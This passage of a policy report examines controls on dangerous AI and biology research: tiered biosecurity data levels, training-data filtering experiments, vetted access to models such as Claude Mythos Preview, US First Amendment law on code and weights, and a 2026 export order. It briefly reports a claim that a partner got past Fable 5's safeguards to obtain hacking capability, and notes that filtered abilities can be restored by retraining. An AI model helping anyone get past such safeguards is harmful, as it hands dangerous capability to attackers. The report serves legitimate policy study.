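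Scher lists 28 possible ways to check that countries are obeying such rules, and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be best at finding secret projects. For known companies, he favours automated checks of their code. He also suggests requiring some researchers to submit results before publication, and cites the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent. The Act is a poor precedent for this because it doesn't require private researchers to submit their results.

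Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. Most scientists want to keep their jobs and stay out of prison. But the estimate assumes that governments enforce the ban credibly, and Scher expects AI systems to do much of the research by the time any treaty takes effect. A secret project could then run copies of a capable model in a hidden data centre and would need few human experts, who might reveal it. Governments would have to find the chips as well as watch the scientists.

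## What would biology-style controls on AI look like?

American oversight of dangerous biology relies on reviewing experiments before they begin and, occasionally, on restricting who sees the results. The AI equivalents would be assessing datasets and models before release and giving the riskiest ones only to vetted users. Training data is a natural place to start because many groups can get the code and computing power to train a biology model, but only a skilled and well-equipped laboratory can produce data on how mutations change a dangerous virus.

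### Biosecurity data levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five **biosecurity data levels** according to what an AI model could learn from it. The name is based on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unconnected.

| Level | What a model could learn | Example of the data | Who could use the data |
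|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | Most biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Viral genomes and protein structures | Registered users, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Measurements of how well a virus binds to the tissues of different species | Users with an accredited identity and a hardware key |
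| 3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Transmission rates for different variants | Users with approval for a particular use, inside a secure system |
| 4 | How viruses from families likely to cause human pandemics could become worse than the known natural strains | Measurements of variants that spread more easily | Users who pass screening beforehand, inside a secure system with the strictest monitoring |

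Levels 2 to 4 consist mainly of functional data, which link a change in a virus to a change in what it does. Bloomfield and colleagues treat such data as more sensitive than plain genetic sequences because biologists find it hard to predict from a sequence alone how a virus will behave in a living body.

Suppose a laboratory plans to measure which mutations help influenza viruses infect human cells. The lead scientist would classify the data before collecting any, ideally with a simple official tool. A university or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and a national board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment itself. Influenza can cause human pandemics, so the data would probably be classified at level 3 or 4.

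The laboratory would then put the results in a **trusted research environment**, a secure computer system that researchers send their programs to instead of downloading the data. OpenSAFELY in England already lets scientists study health records this way. Staff would check whatever left the system, and a scientist who trained a model on the most hazardous data could not remove its weights from the system.

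The scheme covers only new data, so data that is already public would stay public. Governments would lift the restrictions on a pathogen that was causing a significant outbreak. Scientists could appeal against a classification to an independent body.

Some of the proposed safeguards are not ready. Watermarks meant to reveal who leaked a dataset do not reliably survive editing. Level 3 also calls for hardware that hides data even from a system's administrators, but Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that this protection may be impossible to sustain throughout a research project.

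The definitions also need work. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier American policies for asking scientists to judge what an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce, but they define their own levels with the same phrase. They want the national board to replace the phrase with lists of virus families, data types and quantities. Until those lists exist, the levels would be about as hard to apply as the rules they are meant to improve.

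### What happens when a model never sees the data

The case for the levels depends on whether withholding data keeps a model from gaining an ability. Several developers have tested this by leaving data out when training their own models.

Before releasing a small open version of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, its developers removed virus-related data from the training set, along with some proteins from organisms on the US government's list of dangerous agents, according to the model card, *esm3-sm-open-v1*. They also trained a matching model without the filter for comparison. On 28 sets of laboratory measurements from viral proteins, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of mutations was 0.28 for the unfiltered model and 0.17 for the filtered one, where 1 would be perfect. The filtered model's score is about the same as that of a simple method that uses no information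 about the protein family. On 189 sets from other proteins, the correlation was nearly the same for both models (0.46 unfiltered, 0.45 filtered).

The exclusion worked less well for predicting the shapes of viral proteins, where the filtered model was almost as accurate as the unfiltered one (0.56 versus 0.60). The unfiltered model was also mediocre at predicting viral mutations, so the experiment does not show how much the exclusion would weaken a stronger model.

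Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Its developers left out all viruses that infect eukaryotes, according to *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues. The model's predictions did not correlate with the effects of mutations on human viral proteins, and when testers tried to make it produce such proteins, the results were effectively random. It still predicted the effects of mutations in bacterial and human proteins well, and a tool built on it classified variants of a breast cancer gene better than earlier methods. The ESM3 test is better evidence about the effect of filtering, however, because it included a matching model trained on unfiltered data.

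Chatbots learn most of their biology from ordinary text, which is harder to sort than a database of labelled genomes. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch to see whether filtering text would work as well. Their strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. It removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final phase.

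The researchers then tested the models on harmless questions chosen as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. The filtered models did no better than chance when they could not compare the possible answers side by side. In an ordinary multiple-choice format, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one, but the gap was smaller. Their general knowledge and common-sense reasoning did not decline overall.

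The word list was crude. In another version, a small AI classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the final phase and kept nearly half of them (9.4 per cent flagged, 5.0 per cent removed). Both versions added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training, so the extra computing is not a good reason for developers to avoid filtering.

Filtering also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining intended to undo it, more than ten times as many as the safeguards that developers usually add after training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker. Abilities that developers remove by excluding data can partly return after a model's release.

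The language models had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models, and the questions tested factual knowledge, not the ability to help with an experiment. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents but not for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text. Filtering would probably also work poorly for hacking, because a model that learns to write good software also learns much of what it needs to find flaws in it.

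These experiments support the basic idea behind the data levels, since leaving out viral data weakened the models at virus-related tasks. They give less support for emphasizing functional data. ESM3 and Evo 2 lost these abilities when their developers removed sequences, and some other models predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if models can learn enough this way. A revision might put tighter controls on plain viral genomes, which far more scientists use.

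Voluntary exclusion also binds only the developer who chooses it. Jassi Pannu, one of Bloomfield's co-authors, complains in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that developers have no expert guidance on which data are dangerous and have to guess. If the data stay public, another developer can guess differently or exclude nothing. Controlling access to the data would avoid this problem, and it could make open models safer to release, because fewer people could get the data needed to restore what the developer left out.

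### Vetting the users

Leaving sensitive biology data out of training takes an ability away from vaccine designers as well as attackers. Managed access is meant to keep that ability available to people with a good reason to use it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could combine the two by training a model without sensitive biology, then connecting it to a library of that knowledge only when serving a trusted user.

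Filters on requests to biology models cannot always distinguish dangerous designs from safe ones, because scientists cannot reliably predict what a newly designed protein will do. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) therefore proposes vetting users as well, through a three-tier system modelled on the identity checks that banks use against money laundering.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out in more detail who should have access to which models. It divides biology models into four risk levels and sets looser rules for a model that stays on its developer's computers than for one that users can download.

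| Risk level | Example | Who may download it | Who may use it online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Learned from a wide range of genomes but has no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns a common gene-therapy virus to evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
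| 4, high | Learned from dangerous pathogens, with new laboratory data to validate it | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

An ordinary legitimate user might need only a working institutional email address. Someone who had to give a reason for access might also have to show identification or join a video call, and the developer would look for publications or other signs of scientific work. For a specific project, the developer might ask for grant documents or call a colleague. Companies that sell synthetic DNA already make stricter checks than these when a customer orders part of a dangerous pathogen.

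The rules are looser for online use than for downloading a model's weights, because the developer of an online model can watch for unusual requests, keep the safeguards in place and cut off a user. Google DeepMind already does roughly this with AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can use a version online, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights.

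The framework is stricter than current practice in some cases. Evo 2 resembles the level 2 example, so its developers would have had to check who was downloading it, but they released it to everyone. They might reply that leaving viruses out of its training data lowered it to level 1. Carter and Butchello offer their levels as a starting point and do not settle such disputes.

### The release of Claude Mythos Preview

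The best-known use of managed access so far concerned hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at exploiting software flaws for general release. It instead gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software.

*The time window before biological AI spreads* (Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) reports that the programme began with about 50 partners. Anthropic said these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

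The figure of 10,000 counts every flaw found, whether or not it was fixed, and flaws can easily be found faster than they are repaired. We also can't tell from the figure how many the partners would have found with older models. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, an outside review published by the research group Epoch AI in June 2026, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but a less clear practical gain in finding them. Even so, the partners had about two months to use the model before Anthropic released one of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public with extra safeguards.

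Anthropic had several advantages over the officials who, in 2012, could not find a way to share the full H5N1 bird-flu papers only with vetted scientists. As a single company, it could choose the recipients without waiting for governments to agree. It chose them before anyone outside the company had the model, whereas one of the bird-flu scientists had already presented his results at a conference. The partners also used the model without receiving its weights, so they could not pass it on the way a scientist could forward a manuscript. They could still pass on the flaws they found, so the arrangement also depended on trust.

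Export law could have hindered the sharing of the bird-flu papers. It also threatened Glasswing, because the Commerce Department's June 2026 order about foreign users, as worded, covered vetted partners in other countries. A managed access scheme that crosses borders needs the government's agreement beforehand, because otherwise an official can stop it in a day.

Microsoft researchers have since come closer to the arrangement that was missing in the H5N1 case. They studied whether AI-designed sequences could get past the screening of DNA orders and published their results in *Science*, but judged some of the data and tools too risky to post openly. According to Carter and Butchello, Microsoft worked with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-governmental body, to offer different users different levels of access. This is encouraging, but it covers a single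 study from a company that wanted to cooperate, whereas in 2012 the scientists, journals and governments disagreed about whether to withhold anything.

Glasswing would be harder to repeat in biology. Many of its partners had large security teams and already worked closely with Anthropic. Benjamin Trump and colleagues point out that biological expertise is scattered across hospitals, public health laboratories, universities and DNA suppliers. Defenders also need more time in biology than in software. OpenAI has nevertheless begun something similar with Rosalind Biodefense, which gives trusted developers and government partners access to its life-science models for work on biodefence and pandemic preparedness.

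### Who would act as the reviewer?

Funding agencies cannot require reviews at the largest AI companies, which do not depend on research grants. Even a university that builds a biology model with public money may face no review, because the 2026 policy excludes most purely computational research.

Controls on data partly avoid this difficulty. Many of the laboratories that produce the data rely on grants, so a funding agency could restrict what reaches an AI company without having any power over the company. But a company that ran its own experiments would not be covered. This is a serious gap, because Carter and Butchello regard new experimental data as a sign of higher risk.

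Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board whose rules would apply regardless of who funds the work. Its members would be experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Bloomfield and colleagues do not want NIH to run the system permanently, because an agency that funds scientists may not judge their risks objectively. If Congress is slow, NIH could issue a first version for its own grant holders. That version would not cover privately funded laboratories, which the existing biology rules also mostly leave out.

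The proposed board would review data but not finished models, which today are usually reviewed by their developers. Carter and Butchello suggest that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who vet their users. This could persuade a university team that struggles to pay for hosting, but it would give OpenAI or Google little incentive.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary testing before release, which gives governments some influence over the large companies. But the order concerns hacking, and Benjamin Trump and colleagues argue that its 30-day limit is too short to judge biological risks. They propose adding independent auditors with secure access to a company's unreleased systems. Auditors could supply the expertise without a new government agency, but only a law could make a reluctant company give them access.

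### Would medical research suffer?

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) warns that restricting large amounts of biological training data is impractical and more likely to hold back research than to prevent harm. Bloomfield and colleagues would leave most biological data unrestricted, but level 1 of their plan still covers the genomes of every virus that infects animals or plants, including many that threaten nobody.

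The early months of COVID-19 are a good test of such controls. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, reports that scientists posted the first genome openly on 10 January 2020. Vaccine companies were using early data to choose their designs before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Measurements of how the virus entered human cells would probably have been at level 3 or 4. The exemption for outbreaks would have helped only if officials had recognised the danger quickly, and in January nobody knew how far the virus would spread.

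Level 1 might have caused little delay. During the pandemic, scientists around the world shared coronavirus genomes through GISAID, an international database that requires users to register and accept its terms. The higher levels are more worrying. Bloomfield and colleagues report that NIH committees can take months to answer requests for human genetic data. They propose guaranteed deadlines and appeals, but even a deadline of a few weeks could be too long in a pandemic.

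One way to reduce the risk would be to leave data on any newly discovered human disease unrestricted until the board decided otherwise. If the board were overworked, it would then delay the restrictions rather than the vaccine. But some dangerous findings would become public before anyone had reviewed them, and nobody could recall them.

### Who gets left out?

Checks on legitimacy favour people at famous universities. A researcher at a new institute in a poor country may have no recognised email address and few publications, even though the next outbreak could start nearby. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, faces this problem with its planned AI system for pandemic preparedness. It wants to set clear, objective criteria in advance so that responsible users anywhere can get access. It discussed the problem at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026.

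Several of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person, not just an automated check, to assess the information that users provide. Fixed rules like CEPI's make favouritism harder, but flexible ones are better for a good scientist whose circumstances the rules did not foresee. A sensible system could use fixed rules to approve most people quickly and let a person reconsider every refusal.

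Managed access can also help poorer laboratories, because scientists who lack the computers or skills to run a large model can still use an online version through a browser. But online access can end suddenly, as it did for Anthropic's customers in June 2026 when the company switched off Mythos and Fable. Scientists who have downloaded a model's weights can keep using them whatever the developer's government decides.

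### Can companies judge themselves?

A company that decides who may use its model can favour its customers and friends, or present a commercial decision as a safety measure. Benjamin Trump and colleagues warn that a pause before release could become "a moat" or "a liability shield". Developers who decide that no restriction is needed have the same conflict of interest. The scientists behind *Protein Set Transformer*, a model trained on viruses, assessed its biosecurity risk themselves. They rated it low, partly because only 0.2 per cent of those viruses infect humans, and they may well be right.

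Companies know their models best, and they can act before a government notices a problem. Anthropic gave up sales by holding back Mythos Preview, which is some evidence that it took the danger seriously. Holding the model back is weaker evidence that the company chose the right partners, since outsiders could not compare them with the organisations it left out.

Benjamin Trump and colleagues propose letting companies restrict a model temporarily if they publish the reason, the conditions for lifting the restriction and a summary of what defenders achieved in the meantime. Independent auditors would check the details that must stay secret. An online model makes this easier because the company can record who asked for access, who received it and what they did with it.

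## Would US courts uphold these restrictions on AI?

A company can restrict its own model for almost any reason, because the First Amendment binds only the government. When officials order the restriction, a court may have to decide whether the restricted item is speech and, if so, whether the government has a good enough reason and a fair enough procedure. Lawyers usually start with three cases from around 2000, two about encryption programs and one about a program that unlocks DVDs. The rulings were narrower than "code is speech", the phrase people often use to sum them up.

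### What the encryption cases decided

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused him a licence to publish either the program or a paper describing it. Bernstein sued and won in a district court, which held that both were speech (Alan Rozenshtein, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, 2024).

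In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court also ruled for Bernstein, on narrower grounds. It distinguished **source code**, which programmers write and can read, from **object code**, the translated version that a computer runs. The majority held that encryption source code was expressive as cryptographers used it, because they read one another's programs to test ideas. It did not rule on object code. The dissenting judge thought source code was a tool for building encryption machines, even if academics also learned from reading it.

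The *Bernstein* opinion binds no court today. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it after agreeing to rehear the case before a larger panel, but the government then let Bernstein publish and the larger panel never ruled. The lack of a binding ruling matters for AI because the Ninth Circuit covers California, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their headquarters. Judges there may still find the withdrawn opinion persuasive.

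*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still binding precedent in the Sixth Circuit, which includes Ohio and Michigan. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work, but export rules restricted this. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It did not strike down the export rules, but told the lower court to review them under intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to pursue an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and to restrict no more speech than necessary.

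In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit held that even object code can be speech when one programmer uses it to communicate with another. However, it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program made a computer do.

None of the three cases left a binding appeals court ruling against the encryption controls. The one appeals opinion against the controls has no legal force, and *Corley* upheld a restriction on software. Critics of AI controls can use these cases to argue that the government must justify restricting code, but not that it can never restrict code.

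### The Third Circuit's ruling on gun files

A more recent decision is less favourable to software publishers. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes computer files for making guns with 3D printers. New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to residents who lack a gun manufacturer's licence, and the company sued. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, upheld the dismissal of the lawsuit. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) reproduces the opinion.

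The court agreed that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that judges cannot assume it does. They should consider:

- what kind of code it is, such as source code or object code
- how people use it
- who is communicating through it, and with whom
- what purpose it serves
- what, if anything, it communicates

The Third Circuit rejected *Junger*'s comparison of code to a musical score, because some code has a purely functional use and a score does not. The court used an example from the law professor Orin Kerr: robbing a bank can teach people how to rob banks, but the First Amendment doesn't give anyone a right to do it.

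The court's ruling rested on the company's complaint, which gave too little detail about what its files did or communicated. The company had turned down a chance to add more. The court did not decide that gun files are unprotected, but a federal district court in Florida still adopted the five considerations two weeks later.

Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court in August to hear the case. It argues that judges should follow *Junger* and consider what code does when deciding whether a restriction is justified, not when deciding whether the First Amendment applies. This matters in practice because under *Junger* the government has to justify any restriction on source code, while in the Third Circuit a publisher can lose before the government has to justify the restriction.

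New Jersey at first declined to respond to the petition (No. 26-184), but on 24 September the justices asked it to, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. The docket, the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), shows no decision yet on whether to take the case. The justices could take it only to settle a separate dispute about whether it belongs in Texas or New Jersey, which would leave open the question about code.

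### Are model weights speech?

In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a comment to NTIA for its study of open weights, which leading digital-rights groups and academics also signed. Relying on the source-code cases, the comment warned that courts might find that export controls on publishing weights raise First Amendment problems and "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue".

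Rozenshtein thinks this is wrong, because people don't use weights to express ideas to each other. Anyone with a little training can read the source code for a small model, but even an expert learns nothing from reading several billion numbers. The numbers are mainly instructions for a computer. He allows that a ban on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because nobody reads its object code. But most people use models over the internet and never need the weights. He also allows that someone might publish weights as a protest against AI regulation, in which case a court would apply something like intermediate scrutiny.

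Mark and Scher also conclude that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights. They rely partly on the claim that the Ninth Circuit ruled out protection for object code, but the court left that question open.

Rozenshtein has the better argument when a company ships weights to a customer who wants to run the model, but the civil-society argument is stronger when a university group publishes weights so that others can study how a model works. Researchers cannot read the weights directly, but they can analyse them with software, and *Corley* suggests that such an exchange between experts may be speech. The Third Circuit's approach also allows for this, because the court considers who is communicating and why.

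If weights do count as speech, the government can still restrict them under intermediate scrutiny. It would have a good case for a rule limited to models that tests have shown can break into well-defended computers. A rule covering every model above a certain size would be harder to defend, since it would also catch many harmless ones. Evidence about uplift therefore matters in court too, and in 2024 a challenger could have quoted NTIA's own finding that the evidence was too thin.

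### Source code, research papers and outputs

Source code for training a model has stronger First Amendment protection than model weights, but how much depends on the federal circuit. The Sixth Circuit protects source code regardless of its use. In the Third Circuit, a short program that a scientist posts alongside a paper would probably qualify, while a complete training system that a company sells to customers might not.

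Research papers have the strongest protection. Rozenshtein contrasts them with weights, and the Third Circuit's doubts about code do not apply to ordinary prose and equations. The district court in *Bernstein* held that requiring a licence for the Snuffle paper was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Academic research is especially well protected, according to Mark and Scher, while courts may give company research somewhat less protection. The protection of papers is a problem for supporters of controls who worry most about algorithmic insights, because researchers usually share those insights in papers.

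A model has no speech rights of its own, but Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects what people use it to write. An explanation that a user reads is much like a page of a book. But an AI agent might write a program to attack a network and run it without anyone reading it. The Second Circuit has held that communication between a programmer and a computer is not protected speech, so a restriction on code that no one reads should be much easier to defend.

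### Banning publication and licensing release

Mark and Scher argue that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume is unconstitutional. To overcome that presumption, the government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

Judge Warren thought the hydrogen bomb article met this test, but few AI papers would. Suppose a paper explains how to train a model with a tenth of the computing power. It could hurt people only after someone built a new model with the method and then someone misused that model or lost control of it. A judge could accept that this might happen and still not call the harm direct or immediate. Mark and Scher concede that research classification may depend on convincing a court that misaligned AI satisfies the test. A paper that gave a fast, practical attack on a common encryption system would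 be a stronger case, because readers could use it the same day.

Mark and Scher call compulsory safety approval before a model's release an **administrative prior restraint**. They expect courts to allow it if the procedure is fair, even if models count as speech. The Supreme Court set out the main safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time and go to court to defend a refusal, and the court must rule promptly. Officials also need clear standards, so that they cannot refuse a licence just because they dislike the applicant. In the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion, the court found that the encryption rules gave officials too much discretion and set too few deadlines.

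Courts are less strict about permit requirements that do not depend on what the applicant wants to say. The government would argue that a test of a model's hacking skill has nothing to do with its opinions, and that seems right. A test of whether a model gives biased political answers would be much harder to defend.

Thorough testing of a new model may take months, which is hard to reconcile with short deadlines. Mark and Scher also advise regulators to specify exactly when a developer becomes entitled to approval, because anyone legally entitled to a licence has a constitutional right to fair procedures, whether or not the product is speech.

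### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026, which required a licence for foreign users of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had almost none of these safeguards. After Executive Order 14409 set up voluntary testing on 2 June, Anthropic had already given officials an early look at its model and worked with them to reduce the risks, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

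The two sides disagree about why, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and obtain what amounted to a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

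The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. It had sent such letters to the chip maker Nvidia. According to Mayer Brown, the letter to Anthropic cited two legal powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, a regulation, covers exports that might help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

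The second power does not match the order, which covered foreigners from every country. The order applied to anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including people living in the United States and some of Anthropic's staff. Americans also lost access when Anthropic switched both models off.

It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user receives only answers and the model never leaves the company's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that using software remotely did not count as exporting it. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked that power.

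The government might answer that users can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because, under the department's own rules, merely being able to get at a technology does not mean anyone has released it. Rozenshtein has suggested another argument, that some individual answers could be controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to build hacking tools. This is more plausible, but the letter was about the models and did not mention particular answers.

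The order had its firmest legal basis where it restricted foreign employees' access to the weights, because giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can legally count as exporting it. But that rule excludes object code, and the government would like courts to treat weights like object code when someone claims that they are speech. To apply the rule, the government would probably have to argue that weights are technology and not software. Enforcing this part of the order could also have kept out researchers who were needed to fix the model's safeguards. On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction, but not from the one on Fable 5.

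### Why no court ruled on it

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It sued in Washington on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers under export and emergency-powers law. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion wanted the judge to cancel the order and planned to ask for an injunction against enforcing it. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Legion then dropped the case. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case was "never just about Legion", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). She warned that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat.

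*Bernstein* and the *Progressive* case also ended after the government gave way and before a higher court settled the main question. Officials therefore remain free to try the same power again, and nobody can say with confidence that the June order was illegal.

Rozenshtein called the legal theory plausible on its face, and courts often defer to the government on national security. Export law also exempts most of the department's decisions from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies, so a challenger would have to show that officials had exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Based on the published arguments, Legion had a good chance of showing that a worldwide ban on remote access went too far. A narrower order about weights or users in China would have been much harder to overturn.

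Anthropic might have had a different First Amendment claim, that the government was punishing it for its views. In February, Trump banned federal use of its technology after the company refused to loosen contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking skills. In August a federal judge ruled against the Pentagon's separate measures against Anthropic, as Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports. She had said at a July hearing that the government's position seemed at odds with the First Amendment. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) had cautioned that commentators were too quick to predict that the measures would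 fail in court. Another case over the Pentagon's actions is still pending in Washington.

That ruling did not concern export controls, but it suggests that courts will look at officials' motives even when those officials cite national security. A judge can also rule on a retaliation claim without deciding whether a model is speech.

### The review process that followed

After the June order, the administration returned to voluntary review before release. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the order to Anthropic was the compulsory approval system the White House had said it did not want, and that it involved even less process than the voluntary system. HSF Kramer asks how voluntary the review can be now that companies have seen what happened to Anthropic.

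The review framework is hard to judge because the administration had not published it by mid-October. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*).

The framework is probably safer in court than the June order. A company that agrees to delay a release has few grounds to sue, and its customers have even fewer. But this depends on companies continuing to agree. If the government made the same process compulsory, its secrecy would become a serious weakness, because developers could not tell what standard they had to meet and judges could not check whether officials had applied it fairly. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process, which would resolve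 the doubts about legal authority but not necessarily those about speech.

### The firmest legal ground for each control

| What the government restricts | Firmest precedent | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that a company keeps private | Encryption: export licensing | The rule should name the models and countries it covers |
| Weights that a developer wants to publish | Encryption: *Corley*'s approach to harmful software | Probably needs a new law with fair procedures |
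| Source code | Encryption: licensing, with intermediate scrutiny | Courts disagree about when code is speech |
| Research papers | Biology: funding conditions | Does not cover research without federal money |
| Training data | Biology: funding conditions | Does not cover privately funded data |
| Outputs containing nuclear secrets | Nuclear: the Atomic Energy Act | No court has applied the Act to a model |
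| Other dangerous outputs | Encryption: export licensing | Congress would probably have to extend it to remote access |

Encryption gives the government its best legal support for restricting model weights, even though it is the precedent that critics of AI controls usually cite. The government gave up most encryption controls for practical and commercial reasons, without a final court ruling against them. Publication is harder to control than private transfers because export rules generally exempt software and technology that anyone can already obtain.

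Funding conditions are the legally safest way to restrict papers and data, since a scientist who dislikes the terms can refuse the money. But the Supreme Court held in 2013 that the government may not use a grant to control what the recipient says outside the funded programme, so a university that took federal money for one AI project could object if the terms stopped its staff from publishing unrelated work.

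For papers by companies and independent researchers, the government would have to rely on the nuclear precedent. Congress defined what is secret in the Atomic Energy Act, and a judge has enforced that definition against a magazine. A new law on AI research would need an equally clear definition. Even then, officials would have to prove that each paper they wanted to stop was dangerous.

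## How long do restrictions on information last?

Dangerous information does harm only after someone outside the permitted group learns it and finds a way to use it. Secrecy delays the first step. The second depends on materials, skill and money, and can take decades after the secret is out. Libya got a workable atomic bomb design from A. Q. Khan's network but gave up its programme in 2003 without having built a bomb. With published AI weights, the second step involves almost no delay, because anyone with enough computers can run them the same day.

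### Ten secrets and how they got out

The table shows the time from when the information was first restricted until a rival or the public is known to have obtained it. The graphite entry covers only Germany, because Soviet spies learned about American graphite reactors during the war.

| Information | Restricted from | First escape | Time | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite's usefulness in reactors | 1940 | 1945 | 5 years | Official American history of the bomb project |
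| Plutonium as a possible bomb material | 1940 | 1940 | A few months | Rediscovery in Germany |
| Design of the first plutonium bomb | 1944 | 1945 | About a year | Espionage for the Soviet Union |
| Principle of the hydrogen bomb | 1951 | 1954 | 3 years | Soviet rediscovery |
| Western gas centrifuge designs | 1960 | About 1975 | 15 years | Theft by A. Q. Khan |
| Details of the H5N1 bird-flu experiments | 2011 | 2012 | 6 months | Advisers changed their minds |
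| Sequence of a new botulinum toxin | 2013 | By 2015 | Under 2 years | Scientists published it |
| Public-key cryptography, first found at GCHQ, the British codebreaking agency | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years | Rediscovery in the United States |
| Differential cryptanalysis, a codebreaking method | 1974 | About 1990 | 16 years | Rediscovery in Israel |
| RC4, a commercial cipher | 1987 | 1994 | 7 years | Anonymous posting online |

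The median duration of secrecy in the ten cases is about four years. This figure does not apply to secrets in general, because these are famous cases and nobody can list the secrets that never came out. Rediscovery ended four of the ten, theft or leaks three, and deliberate release three. Both biological cases ended in deliberate release, so they provide little evidence of how long biologists could keep a secret if they were determined to. The ten cases do not include the export controls on products such as PGP, because those products contained no secret.

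American physicists held back the graphite and plutonium papers in the same year, but only the graphite secret lasted. Quist suggests in *Security Classification of Information* that the plutonium paper, if published, might have led German scientists to an easier way of getting bomb material. But the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker reached much the same idea within months. The graphite secret lasted because German scientists got their own graphite measurement wrong, which nobody in America could have counted on.

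Restrictions can also keep information from some groups for longer than from others. Soviet scientists had the hydrogen bomb principle three years after the Americans, but the American public did not learn it until the *Progressive* affair in 1979, twenty-eight years after the discovery.

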